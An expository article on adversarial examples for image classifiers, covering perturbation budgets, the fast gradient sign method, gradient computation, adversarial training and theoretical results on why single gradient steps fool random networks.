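# How hard it is to find adversarial inputs for deep neural networks

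## Adversarial inputs, and the difference between existing and being found

An adversarial input is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, a program changes the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network then labels it as something else. Most of the literature calls such inputs adversarial examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks are prone to them, but how hard they are to find is a separate question. The difficulty depends on the network, how large a change the searcher may make, how much of the network's internals the searcher can see, and how much computation and skilled work go into the search.

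### Scores, loss and margin

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship or truck, and 10,000 of the images are set aside for testing. Every pixel has a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

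A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a class. A neural network first turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores (logits, in the literature), one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The answer is "cat", with 2 points to spare. That lead is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

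$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct class, and z_j(x) is the score for class j. The network classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative.

Training uses another number, the loss, which grows as the answer gets worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the ten scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For the cat above, that probability is about 0.87 and the loss is about 0.14. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its scores. A search for an adversarial input keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss or lower the margin. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the margin because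 scores respond to changes in the image more linearly than probabilities do, which makes them easier to push in a chosen direction.

### How small is small

Finding an adversarial input is trivial if there is no limit on how much the input can change, since one can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines an adversarial input as one that lies within a stated distance ε of a natural input and that the network gets wrong. Some papers also require that the network get the natural input right, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count.

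The distance ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists the usual measures, called norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ0 counts how many numbers have changed.

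For the small pictures, the usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 published defended networks with results at that setting, against 20 at the other common one, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ∞ budget is written as a fraction because programs rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, each of the 3,072 values may move up or down by at most eight steps out of 255, about 3 percent of the range. A mid-grey value of 128 may end anywhere between 120 and 136, and all the values may move at once, each in its own direction. The ℓ2 budget is tighter for changes that cover the whole picture, because it allows each value only a little over two steps when divided evenly. But it also allows a single value to move through half its range if the others stay fixed.

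These are conventions, and they are disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that a standard attack has altered by that much. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but hold that a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A figure at 8/255 is best read as the result of a search under fixed rules, and is weak evidence of what a fraudster with a printed photograph could do.

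### The first searches

Work on deceiving classifiers is older than deep learning. Serban and colleagues trace it to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing e-mails but did not ask how small the edits could be. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took up that question in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they chose a wrong label and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, to search for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried. The method is now outdated, and by 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already described it as needing too much computation for use inside training and offered one that needed much less.

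Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to the images for comparison, and it did far less damage. They pictured the adversarial inputs as lying in pockets close to each image but very hard to find by random sampling.

Arithmetic from Goodfellow and colleagues shows why random changes do so badly. If a classifier's margin is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights of roughly equal size w, then moving every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 3,072 × (8/255) × w, or about 96w. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically changes by about 1.7w. One well-chosen change would therefore cause the classifier to mislabel an image with a margin of 20w, while trillions of separate random attempts would fail. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that an adversarial input can exist well within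 the budget even though a random search will not find it.

### Two forms of the task

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort the methods that came later into two families. A fixed-budget search looks for the worst error within a given distance:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here δ is the change to the image and L the loss. A minimum-norm search, like the one from 2013, looks for the smallest change that causes any error at all:

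$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the answer on } x+\delta \text{ is not } y$$

In both cases the altered image must still be a valid image. People usually report the first kind as a success rate at one budget and the second as a median distance, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. The second kind gives more information, because an adversarial input at a distance of 5/255 also counts as a success at every larger budget, and the distances for a whole test set give a curve of accuracy against budget.

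The searcher may also want a particular wrong answer, such as "truck" for the cat. This targeted search is never easier than the untargeted one, because any cat picture that the network labels "truck" also succeeds as an untargeted example.

### What success and failure prove

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered image through the network and measuring its distance from the original. If the label is wrong and the image is close enough to the original, this proves that an adversarial input exists, even if the method that found it was lucky or clumsy.

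A failed attack can't be checked this way. At 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 permitted settings, so the cat image has roughly 10^3780 permitted variants, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. Mu and Lim (2025) make the same point in *Get Global Guarantees* about smaller greyscale images of handwritten digits, each of which can have more than 10^200 neighbours. They write that when an attack runs out of steps, it gives no information about whether an adversarial input exists. Random testing is weaker still. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a failure. Showing that no adversarial input exists requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that covers every permitted change.

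This asymmetry affects the field's standard measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to cause errors within the budget. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains, this figure is only an upper bound on the share that no permitted change can flip, because a stronger attack may be found. The bound can be very loose. Uesato and colleagues re-examined PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean an image before classifying it. At a budget of eight steps, it kept 75 percent robust accuracy under the original style of evaluation but less than 10 percent under their search. The adversarial inputs already existed, but the earlier attack had missed them. The researchers use the term "obscurity" for the gap between the true risk and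 the risk that an attack exposes.

For an ordinary, undefended network, there is little gap between adversarial inputs existing and being found. Salvatore and colleagues report one that classifies 94.78 percent of the small test pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero, meaning that AutoAttack, the standard bundle of four attacks, finds an adversarial input within 8/255 of every picture the network gets right. They propose a geometric explanation, in which the images that such a network confidently labels "cat" vary along some 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about ten for real photographs of one class, so almost any image is close to one that the network wrongly labels "cat". The 3,060 figure is probably due partly to their method, which grew the sample images from random noise that already varied in every dimension.

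For defended networks, it is uncertain how many pictures have adversarial inputs. The most robust of the 98 networks in Bunzel's count classifies 93.6 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28 percent after AutoAttack. The attack therefore proved that adversarial inputs exist for about 18 percent of the pictures, and it found none for three quarters of them. Those three quarters may have none, or a better attack may find them. The figures come from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that began from the observation that such evaluations are error-prone and tend to overestimate robustness (*RobustBench*, 2020). Robust accuracy is also an average, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a figure of 90 percent gives no information about which images are easiest to attack.

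### Measuring the effort

Difficulty can be measured in several ways, and a search that is easy by one measure may be hard by another. The most common measure is the size of the change needed. An image that the model misclassifies after a change of 1/255 is an easier target than one that requires a change of 8/255.

Computation is usually measured in passes through the network. A forward pass evaluates the network once, and a backward pass uses backpropagation to compute derivatives that can guide the search. Cinà and colleagues count passes rather than steps because some attacks restart many times or tune their own settings as they run, so a single step can involve several passes.

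The difficulty of finding adversarial inputs also depends on the attacker's access to the system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one by an attacker with little or no knowledge of it, who can perhaps only submit inputs and read the answers. For a neural network, a white-box attacker has the weights and derivatives, while a black-box attacker has at most the outputs. The natural measure of effort in a black-box attack is the number of queries, or inputs submitted to the system, since the owner may charge for them or notice them. A network that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

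The last measure of difficulty is human labour, which is the hardest to quantify. When a defence blocks the standard attacks, someone has to work out why and design a search suited to that defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Each had survived its designers' own attempts to break it, so those attempts probably did not fail for lack of passes through the network.

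### Slope, curvature and training against attacks

How hard a search is also depends on how the margin varies as the image changes. The slope is the rate of that change, and the Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the slope. If the cat image has a margin of 2 and the slope never exceeds 3 per unit of ℓ2 distance, then a change within a budget of 0.5 can reduce the margin by at most 1.5, so no adversarial input exists within that budget. As Szegedy and colleagues noted, a large bound doesn't show that adversarial inputs exist or rule them out, because the network may not be that steep near the image.

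Curvature is how fast the slope changes along the way. When it is low, the network behaves almost like the weighted sum above, and a direction that looks harmful at the original image stays harmful across the whole budget. High curvature makes that direction unreliable after a short distance, so the search has to keep correcting it.

Training can change both whether adversarial inputs exist and how hard they are to find. In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, the trainer keeps generating adversarial inputs against the network as it learns and trains it to answer them correctly. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, on handwritten digits, cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. They measured this with the same quick, one-step attack they had trained against, so the error rate under the best possible attack is at least 17.9 percent.

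## Computing an attack direction by backpropagation

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is quick because it reuses the procedure that trains the network. To improve a network, a training program needs to know how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives together, using the chain rule to work backwards from the output one layer at a time. According to Nielsen's textbook *Neural networks and deep learning*, the algorithm dates to the 1970s, but few people saw its importance until a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. If the program continues the calculation past the first weights to the image, it obtains the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. These derivatives make up the input gradient, which an attacker can use to determine which way to move each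 value.

### A small network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the output be the margin m:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;-x_1+3x_2),\qquad m=h_1-h_2$$

For the input (0.6, 0.4), the forward pass gives h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0.6 and m = 0.2, so the network is right by a small margin.

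The backward pass starts at the output. Raising h₁ a little raises m by the same amount, and raising h₂ lowers it by the same amount, so the derivatives at the two hidden units are 1 and −1. Both weighted sums are positive, which means that both ReLUs pass small changes through unaltered. (A unit with a negative sum would pass nothing, and its derivative would be zero.) Each input affects the margin through both units, so the last step multiplies along each route and adds the results:

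$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_1}=1\cdot 2+(-1)(-1)=3,\qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_2}=1\cdot(-1)+(-1)\cdot 3=-4$$

To lower the margin, an attacker reduces x₁ and raises x₂. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the new input is (0.55, 0.45). The hidden values become 0.65 and 0.80 and the margin becomes −0.15, so the network is now wrong. The three other ways to move both inputs by 0.05 give margins of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55, so the network is still correct in those cases.

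The gradient predicted this result exactly, since 0.2 − 0.05 × (3 + 4) = −0.15, because the network is linear as long as neither ReLU switches on or off. In this direction the first unit switches off once the change reaches about 0.27, and after that the change affects the margin through only one of the two routes. At a change of 0.4 the gradient predicts a margin of −2.6, but the true value is −2.2. A large network has many ReLUs, some of which switch after tiny changes, so its gradient is only an approximation over any realistic budget.

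Training uses the same backward pass as far as the hidden units. To get the derivative for a weight, the program then multiplies the derivative at the unit by the input that the weight acts on, whereas an attack multiplies it by the weight. The weight of 2 on x₁ has the derivative 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the weight of 3 on x₂ has −1 × 0.4 = −0.4. A training step affects the network's answers to every image, so the program averages these derivatives over many images, while an attack needs only the gradient for the image it alters. In the code for AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial on AI security, the attack differs from a training step mainly in that it takes the derivative with respect to the image and increases the loss instead of reducing it.

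### What the gradient costs

Someone who could not run backpropagation could still estimate the gradient by finite differences. They would run the network once on the original image, then once more for each value in it, changing only that value slightly and recording how much the loss changed. For an image of 3,072 numbers, this takes 3,073 forward passes. Each estimate also has some error, because the slope changes over a large adjustment and rounding hides the effect of a very small one.

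Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with a small multiple of the computation in one forward pass, often about 4 to 5 times as much, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). For these pictures, finite differences would take 600 to 800 times as much computation as backpropagation. The multiple does not grow with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so finite differences would need 150,529 forward passes, while backpropagation would still need the equivalent of a handful. ReLUs have no derivative at zero, where their slope jumps from 0 to 1, but *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) derives a bound that covers such functions too. In that bound, the multiple depends on the elementary operations in the program and not on the number of inputs.

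Backpropagation is efficient because it works backwards from a single output, computing the derivative at each hidden unit once and using it for every input that feeds the unit. Forward differentiation follows the influence of one input through the network and has to start again for the next. Working backwards requires more memory. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that the program has to store intermediate values from the forward pass, and that in the worst case the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. Hardware that can train a network has enough memory for this. For CIFAR-10, computing the input gradient for all 10,000 test images takes about a fifth of the work of one ordinary training pass through the 50,000 training images.

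### The fast gradient sign method

Given the gradient, an attacker still has to decide how far to move each value. For small changes, the loss is approximately its current value plus the gradient times the change:

$$L(x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(x,y)+\sum_{i} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here gᵢ is the i-th component of the input gradient. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise every term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best change is therefore

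$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, its ℓ1 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The program adds δ to the image, clips any value that has left the legal range, and stops.

For a linear score, the expansion has no error, so the method is exact. Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, show that the score in this case moves by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states more generally that FGSM finds the worst permitted change if the gradient is constant throughout the box of permitted images. Theorists have since proved that one step is also enough for certain networks that are only approximately linear.

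An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so keeping only the signs of the gradient wastes nothing, even though a value that hardly affects the loss then moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Under an ℓ2 budget, the values share one limit, and the best change is proportional to the gradient itself. In the two-input network, the best step under an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 changes x₁ by −0.03 and x₂ by +0.04, which brings the margin to −0.05.

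AI Village compared three kinds of step on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Adding ε times the raw gradient mostly failed, because the gradients had lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003 and the images barely changed. Rescaling every gradient to the same length worked much better, and taking the sign worked best. But the sign step had an unfair advantage over the rescaled one because it was about 55 times as long: a change of ε in each of 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of about 55ε. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) held the total size of the change equal and found that a repeated version of the sign method needed more steps than the other methods. The sign is the best choice when the budget is an ℓ∞ limit, but it has no general advantage under other limits.

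The raw gradients are so short because the network is confident. For the cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. For the cat picture with scores of 6, 4 and eight zeros, "dog" has a probability of about 0.117 and the other eight classes have about 0.017 between them. The gradient therefore points mostly towards raising the dog score relative to the cat score, which is also the direction that lowers the margin. If the network were 99.999 percent sure of "cat", every pⱼ would be tiny and so would the gradient, but its signs would still be usable unless the numbers became so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

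The method also takes little skill. The tutorials for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, include one in which the reader uses the method to fool a classifier of handwritten digits.

### Why random noise fails

The earlier arithmetic for a linear score assumed weights of equal size, for which the sign step moves the score about 55 times as far as typical random noise. Real weights vary in size, and the comparison is easy to repeat for d weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The sign step makes every contribution harmful and moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

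$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\sigma\, d\,\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

Random sign noise also moves every value by ε, but picks each direction by the toss of a coin. Its effect on the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

The ratio of the two is √(2d/π), which is about 44 for d = 3,072. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm, so the difference comes entirely from their direction.

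Only about one random pattern in 200,000 lowers the score by at least a tenth as much as the sign step does, and the chance that one lowers it by half as much is below one in 10^100. The ratio of the sign step's effect to a typical random pattern's also grows with the size of the image, reaching about 310 for a photograph with 150,528 numbers. In the two-input network, by contrast, one random pattern in four was adversarial, so an attacker could find one by guessing, without a gradient.

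The same cancellation makes noise a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbation. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2 percent after training with random signs and 90.4 percent after training with uniform noise. Both rates are close to the undefended network's 89.4 percent and far above the rate after training on FGSM examples.

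### One step against undefended networks

In the first results, from 2014, FGSM was tested on handwritten digits with a budget of a quarter of the full brightness range. It produced an error rate of 99.9 percent on a single-layer classifier and 89.4 percent on a maxout network, a deeper type in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 percent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6 percent. These budgets are not comparable with the 8/255 that is now standard. The digit budget is eight times as large, although the digits stay legible because they are almost purely black and white. The CIFAR-10 budget applied to images that the researchers had first rescaled in a different way.

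Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that adversarial inputs exist because networks are too linear, contrary to earlier speculation that blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Designers choose components such as ReLUs because nearly linear functions are easy to train, but such functions also let many small changes add up. When they moved a digit image along the FGSM direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer held over a long continuous stretch, which does not fit the idea that adversarial inputs lie in scattered pockets. And when a maxout network and a single-layer classifier both misclassified the same attacked image, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time, as one would expect if both had learned similar weights.

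Experiments on larger images show a limit to how linear networks are. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a Google classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM caused error rates of 63 to 69 percent at budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255. They also used a variant that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, either in one step or in many small ones. The table gives the percentage of images that the network still classified correctly. The last two rows are for a network trained on one-step attacks.

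| Network | Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | One step | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary training | Many steps | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| One-step adversarial training | One step | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| One-step adversarial training | Many steps | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

On the ordinary network, the single step does no more damage at a budget of 16 than at 4, although the many-step attack finds an adversarial input within 16 for nearly every image. If the network were linear, a budget eight times as large would move its scores eight times as far. A linear approximation is good at a budget of 2, where the two attacks are fairly close, and poor at 16. The choice of target also mattered, since a many-step attack that only moved away from the correct class left 25.9 percent of the images correctly classified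 at the largest budget.

Linearity also does not guarantee that an adversarial input exists. If the score is linear, one gradient step will find an adversarial input whenever there is one, but there is one only when the margin is smaller than ε times the ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient.

### Training against the single step

Adversarial training on one-step attacks can make adversarial inputs harder to find with a single step without eliminating them. In the table, this training raises accuracy under the one-step attack at a budget of 16 from 29.5 to 73.9 percent, close to the network's 77.6 percent on unaltered images. Under the many-step attack, accuracy is only 1.5 percent, hardly better than without the training.

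Part of the apparent gain can come from the attack revealing the correct label. FGSM uses that label to compute its change, and the change is so regular that a network can learn to recognise the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained and tested with FGSM could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. They advised evaluators to use one-step attacks that do not depend on the correct label, as they did for their own table.

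*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on one-step attacks either by becoming robust or by having a loss so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there is a poor indication of how to attack it. Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, at a budget of 16. One gradient step caused 26.6 percent errors. Spending half the budget on a random step and the rest on a gradient step raised this to 64.8 percent. Two gradient steps caused only 58.3 percent, so a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. The gradient near the image was longer on average than in the undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss was not flat there. Attacks computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3 percent errors, which was also more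 than one step along the network's own gradient caused.

The change can happen suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) used the term catastrophic overfitting for a drop to zero, during one-step training, in accuracy under PGD (projected gradient descent, the standard many-step attack). Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Within one epoch, a single pass through the training images, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 to 0.0 percent while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine, which is 1 for a linear function, fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

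This counts against the hypothesis that excess linearity causes adversarial inputs. The network was almost linear across the budget when it resisted PGD on 40 percent of the images, and it had lost nearly all its linearity when it resisted on none. A small part of a network may be enough to produce the curvature. In a network with one layer and four filters, the researchers traced it to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

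Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 percent while accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44 to 11 percent. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5 percent along this path, but about three quarters of the robustness disappeared, so minimizing the loss did almost nothing to push the weights back. A weak multi-step attack could also fail to reveal the collapse, since measured accuracy rose to 86 percent under an attack with three small steps.

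The remedies mostly keep the network close to linear within the budget, or keep the step small enough to stay where the network is close to linear. *Fast is better than free* recommends starting from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit to a smaller average change to the input. They found that cutting the step from 8/255 to 7/255 instead did almost as well, giving 45.35 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60 percent for the random start. The random start also failed at budgets of 10/255 and above. Their own remedy penalises the network when its gradients at different points within the budget point in different directions. This prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower.

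Newer one-step methods train networks that are nearly as robust as those trained with many-step methods. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. The best one-step method reached 50.1 percent accuracy under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training, while the best many-step method reached 50.5 percent after 117 minutes. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3 percent, even with the best weights saved during training.

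## When one gradient step is provably enough

On Inception v3, one gradient step did nearly as much damage as many steps when the perturbation budget was small, which suggests that the network is close to linear over short distances. These measurements don't explain why a network with thousands of ReLUs should be close to linear, but theorists can explain it for networks with random weights, the usual state of a network before training. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covers the case of one hidden layer.

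A random network has learned nothing, so the theorems count any change in its answer as a success, not only a change from correct to incorrect. They also assume a single output f(x) whose sign gives one of two answers, so |f(x)| serves as the margin.

### Three facts about a random network

The network has d inputs and k hidden units:

$$f(x)=\frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1\cdot x)+a_2\,\psi(w_2\cdot x)+\dots+a_k\,\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

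Here ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU, and w_ℓ is the weight vector of hidden unit ℓ. Each weight is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d, and each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has Euclidean length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. With this scaling, each weighted sum w_ℓ·x is a standard Gaussian, however large the network is.

The proof rests on three facts, which hold with high probability when d is large and ψ is smooth:

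$$|f(x)|=O(1),\qquad \|\nabla f(x)\|=\Theta(1),\qquad \|\nabla^2 f(x)\|=\tilde O\!\left(1/\sqrt{d}\right)$$

The output is of order 1 because its k terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order √k, which the formula divides by √k. The gradient's length is of order 1 for a similar reason. The last quantity, the norm of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. It is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

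The bound on the Hessian has to hold in every direction. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the second derivative is only about 1/d, because each unit's weights have a component of about 1/√d in that direction and the second derivative contains the square of that component. But proving the bound for all directions at once requires checking a number of them that grows exponentially with d, which weakens the bound from 1/d to 1/√d.

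Together, these facts mean that the attacker needs to move the input only a constant distance to bring the output to zero, and that the gradient hardly changes along the way. The input has length √d, so the necessary change becomes a smaller fraction of it as d grows.

### A worked case with 3,072 inputs

For the ReLU, the output typically has a size of √½, or about 0.7. The gradient has about the same length, since half the units are active. A linear estimate therefore puts the output at zero after a step of length 1 against the gradient. An input with 3,072 values of typical size 1 has a length of √3072, or about 55.4, so the step is 1.8 percent of the input's length. With the sign method, the same estimate gives a change of about 0.023 to every value.

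The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. Bubeck and colleagues bound the error with a lemma that holds for any continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere. Suppose that the attacker wants to change the output by η and takes the step that would do so if the function were linear. Then

$$\left|f\!\left(x+\frac{\eta}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\nabla f(x)\right)-\big(f(x)+\eta\big)\right|\;\le\;|\eta|\,\sup_{\|\delta\|\le |\eta|/\|\nabla f(x)\|}\frac{\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

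The left side is the distance by which the output misses its target. The fraction on the right is the relative change in the gradient within the step's reach. If the gradient changes by at most 10 percent of its length, the output misses by at most 10 percent of η. To prove the bound, note that the step follows a straight line, so the total change in the output is the average slope along that line times the distance. The slope at any point on the line differs from the initial slope by at most the size of the change in the gradient.

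In the example, an attacker who wants some room for error might aim for a change of −0.84, which takes a step of length 1.2 and makes the target −0.14. The answer flips as long as the gradient changes by less than a sixth of its length.

### Why the kinks do little harm

The Hessian argument does not apply to the ReLU, because it has a kink at zero. The gradient of a ReLU network stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. In the two-unit network above, one switch removed one of the only two paths from the input to the margin. In a wide network with k units, each unit contributes only about 1/√k to the gradient, which is about 0.002 for 200,000 units.

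The step also switches few units. A change δ switches a unit only if w_ℓ·δ is large enough to reverse the sign of w_ℓ·x. The typical size of w_ℓ·x is 1, while for a change of length 1.2 the typical size of w_ℓ·δ is 1.2/55.4, or about 0.02. Only units whose weighted sum was close to zero can switch, and for a change in a fixed direction about 0.7 percent of all units do. Their contributions point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the gradient changes by about √0.007, or 0.08. This is 12 percent of the gradient's length of 0.7, less than a sixth, so the step in the example succeeds.

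This calculation assumes the direction is independent of the weights, but an attacker computes the gradient from the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore have to bound the change in every direction at once. They cover the neighbourhood of the input with a fine grid and show that at most 4d units switch between a grid point and any point close to it. Those units matter little if k is much larger than d, so the ReLU theorem requires k to exceed d by a factor of about log² d. The theorem also sets an upper limit on k, and this limit grows almost exponentially with a power of d.

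The guarantee holds only at very large sizes. With 3,072 inputs and 200,000 hidden units, the bound in the proof allows the gradient to change by more than 90 within a distance of 1, which is over a hundred times the gradient's length. For images of this size, the evidence for near-linearity comes from estimates like the one above and from experiments. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks at each size with 100 random inputs each, and one step along the gradient flipped every answer once d and k were both above 50. This success rate is weak evidence at small sizes, because they allowed steps of up to about 14 units and an input with 50 values is only 7 units long. They also found that the smallest step multiplier that worked and the length of the gradient stayed about constant as d and k grew, which is stronger evidence. They found the same in networks with up to six hidden layers,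 although the deeper ones had to be larger before every answer flipped.

In the ReLU model, an attacker does not need the gradient at each particular input. Bubeck and colleagues point out that their proof also works for a step along the sum of all the vectors a_ℓw_ℓ, which is the same for every input. About half the units are active at any input, so the output changes by about 0.5 per unit of distance in this direction. The attacker needs a step of 1.4 instead of 1, and can reuse it on other inputs by choosing the sign for each.

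### Other widths and greater depth

Bubeck and colleagues were extending a theorem from Daniely and Schacham (2020), *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before it. For these networks, Daniely and Schacham proved that gradient flow, an idealised search with infinitely many tiny steps, flips the answer within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

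Their proof shows that the gradient stays large, but not that it keeps its direction. Within the relevant distance, only a few of the strongly active units switch off. In a wide random layer that feeds a narrow one, the remaining units can still move the narrow layer's values in every direction. A large gradient is enough for a search that recomputes the gradient as it goes, because the output keeps falling as long as the gradient isn't zero. A single long step also requires the gradient to keep roughly the same direction.

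Daniely and Schacham measured the change by its ℓ2 length because an earlier theorem, about altering only a few input values, put no limit on the size of each alteration. Suppose a linear classifier has d inputs, weights no larger than 1/√d and an output of 1. An attacker who alters a single input value has to move it by at least √d to bring the output to zero. With 3,072 inputs, that means moving a value that should lie between −1 and 1 by at least 55.

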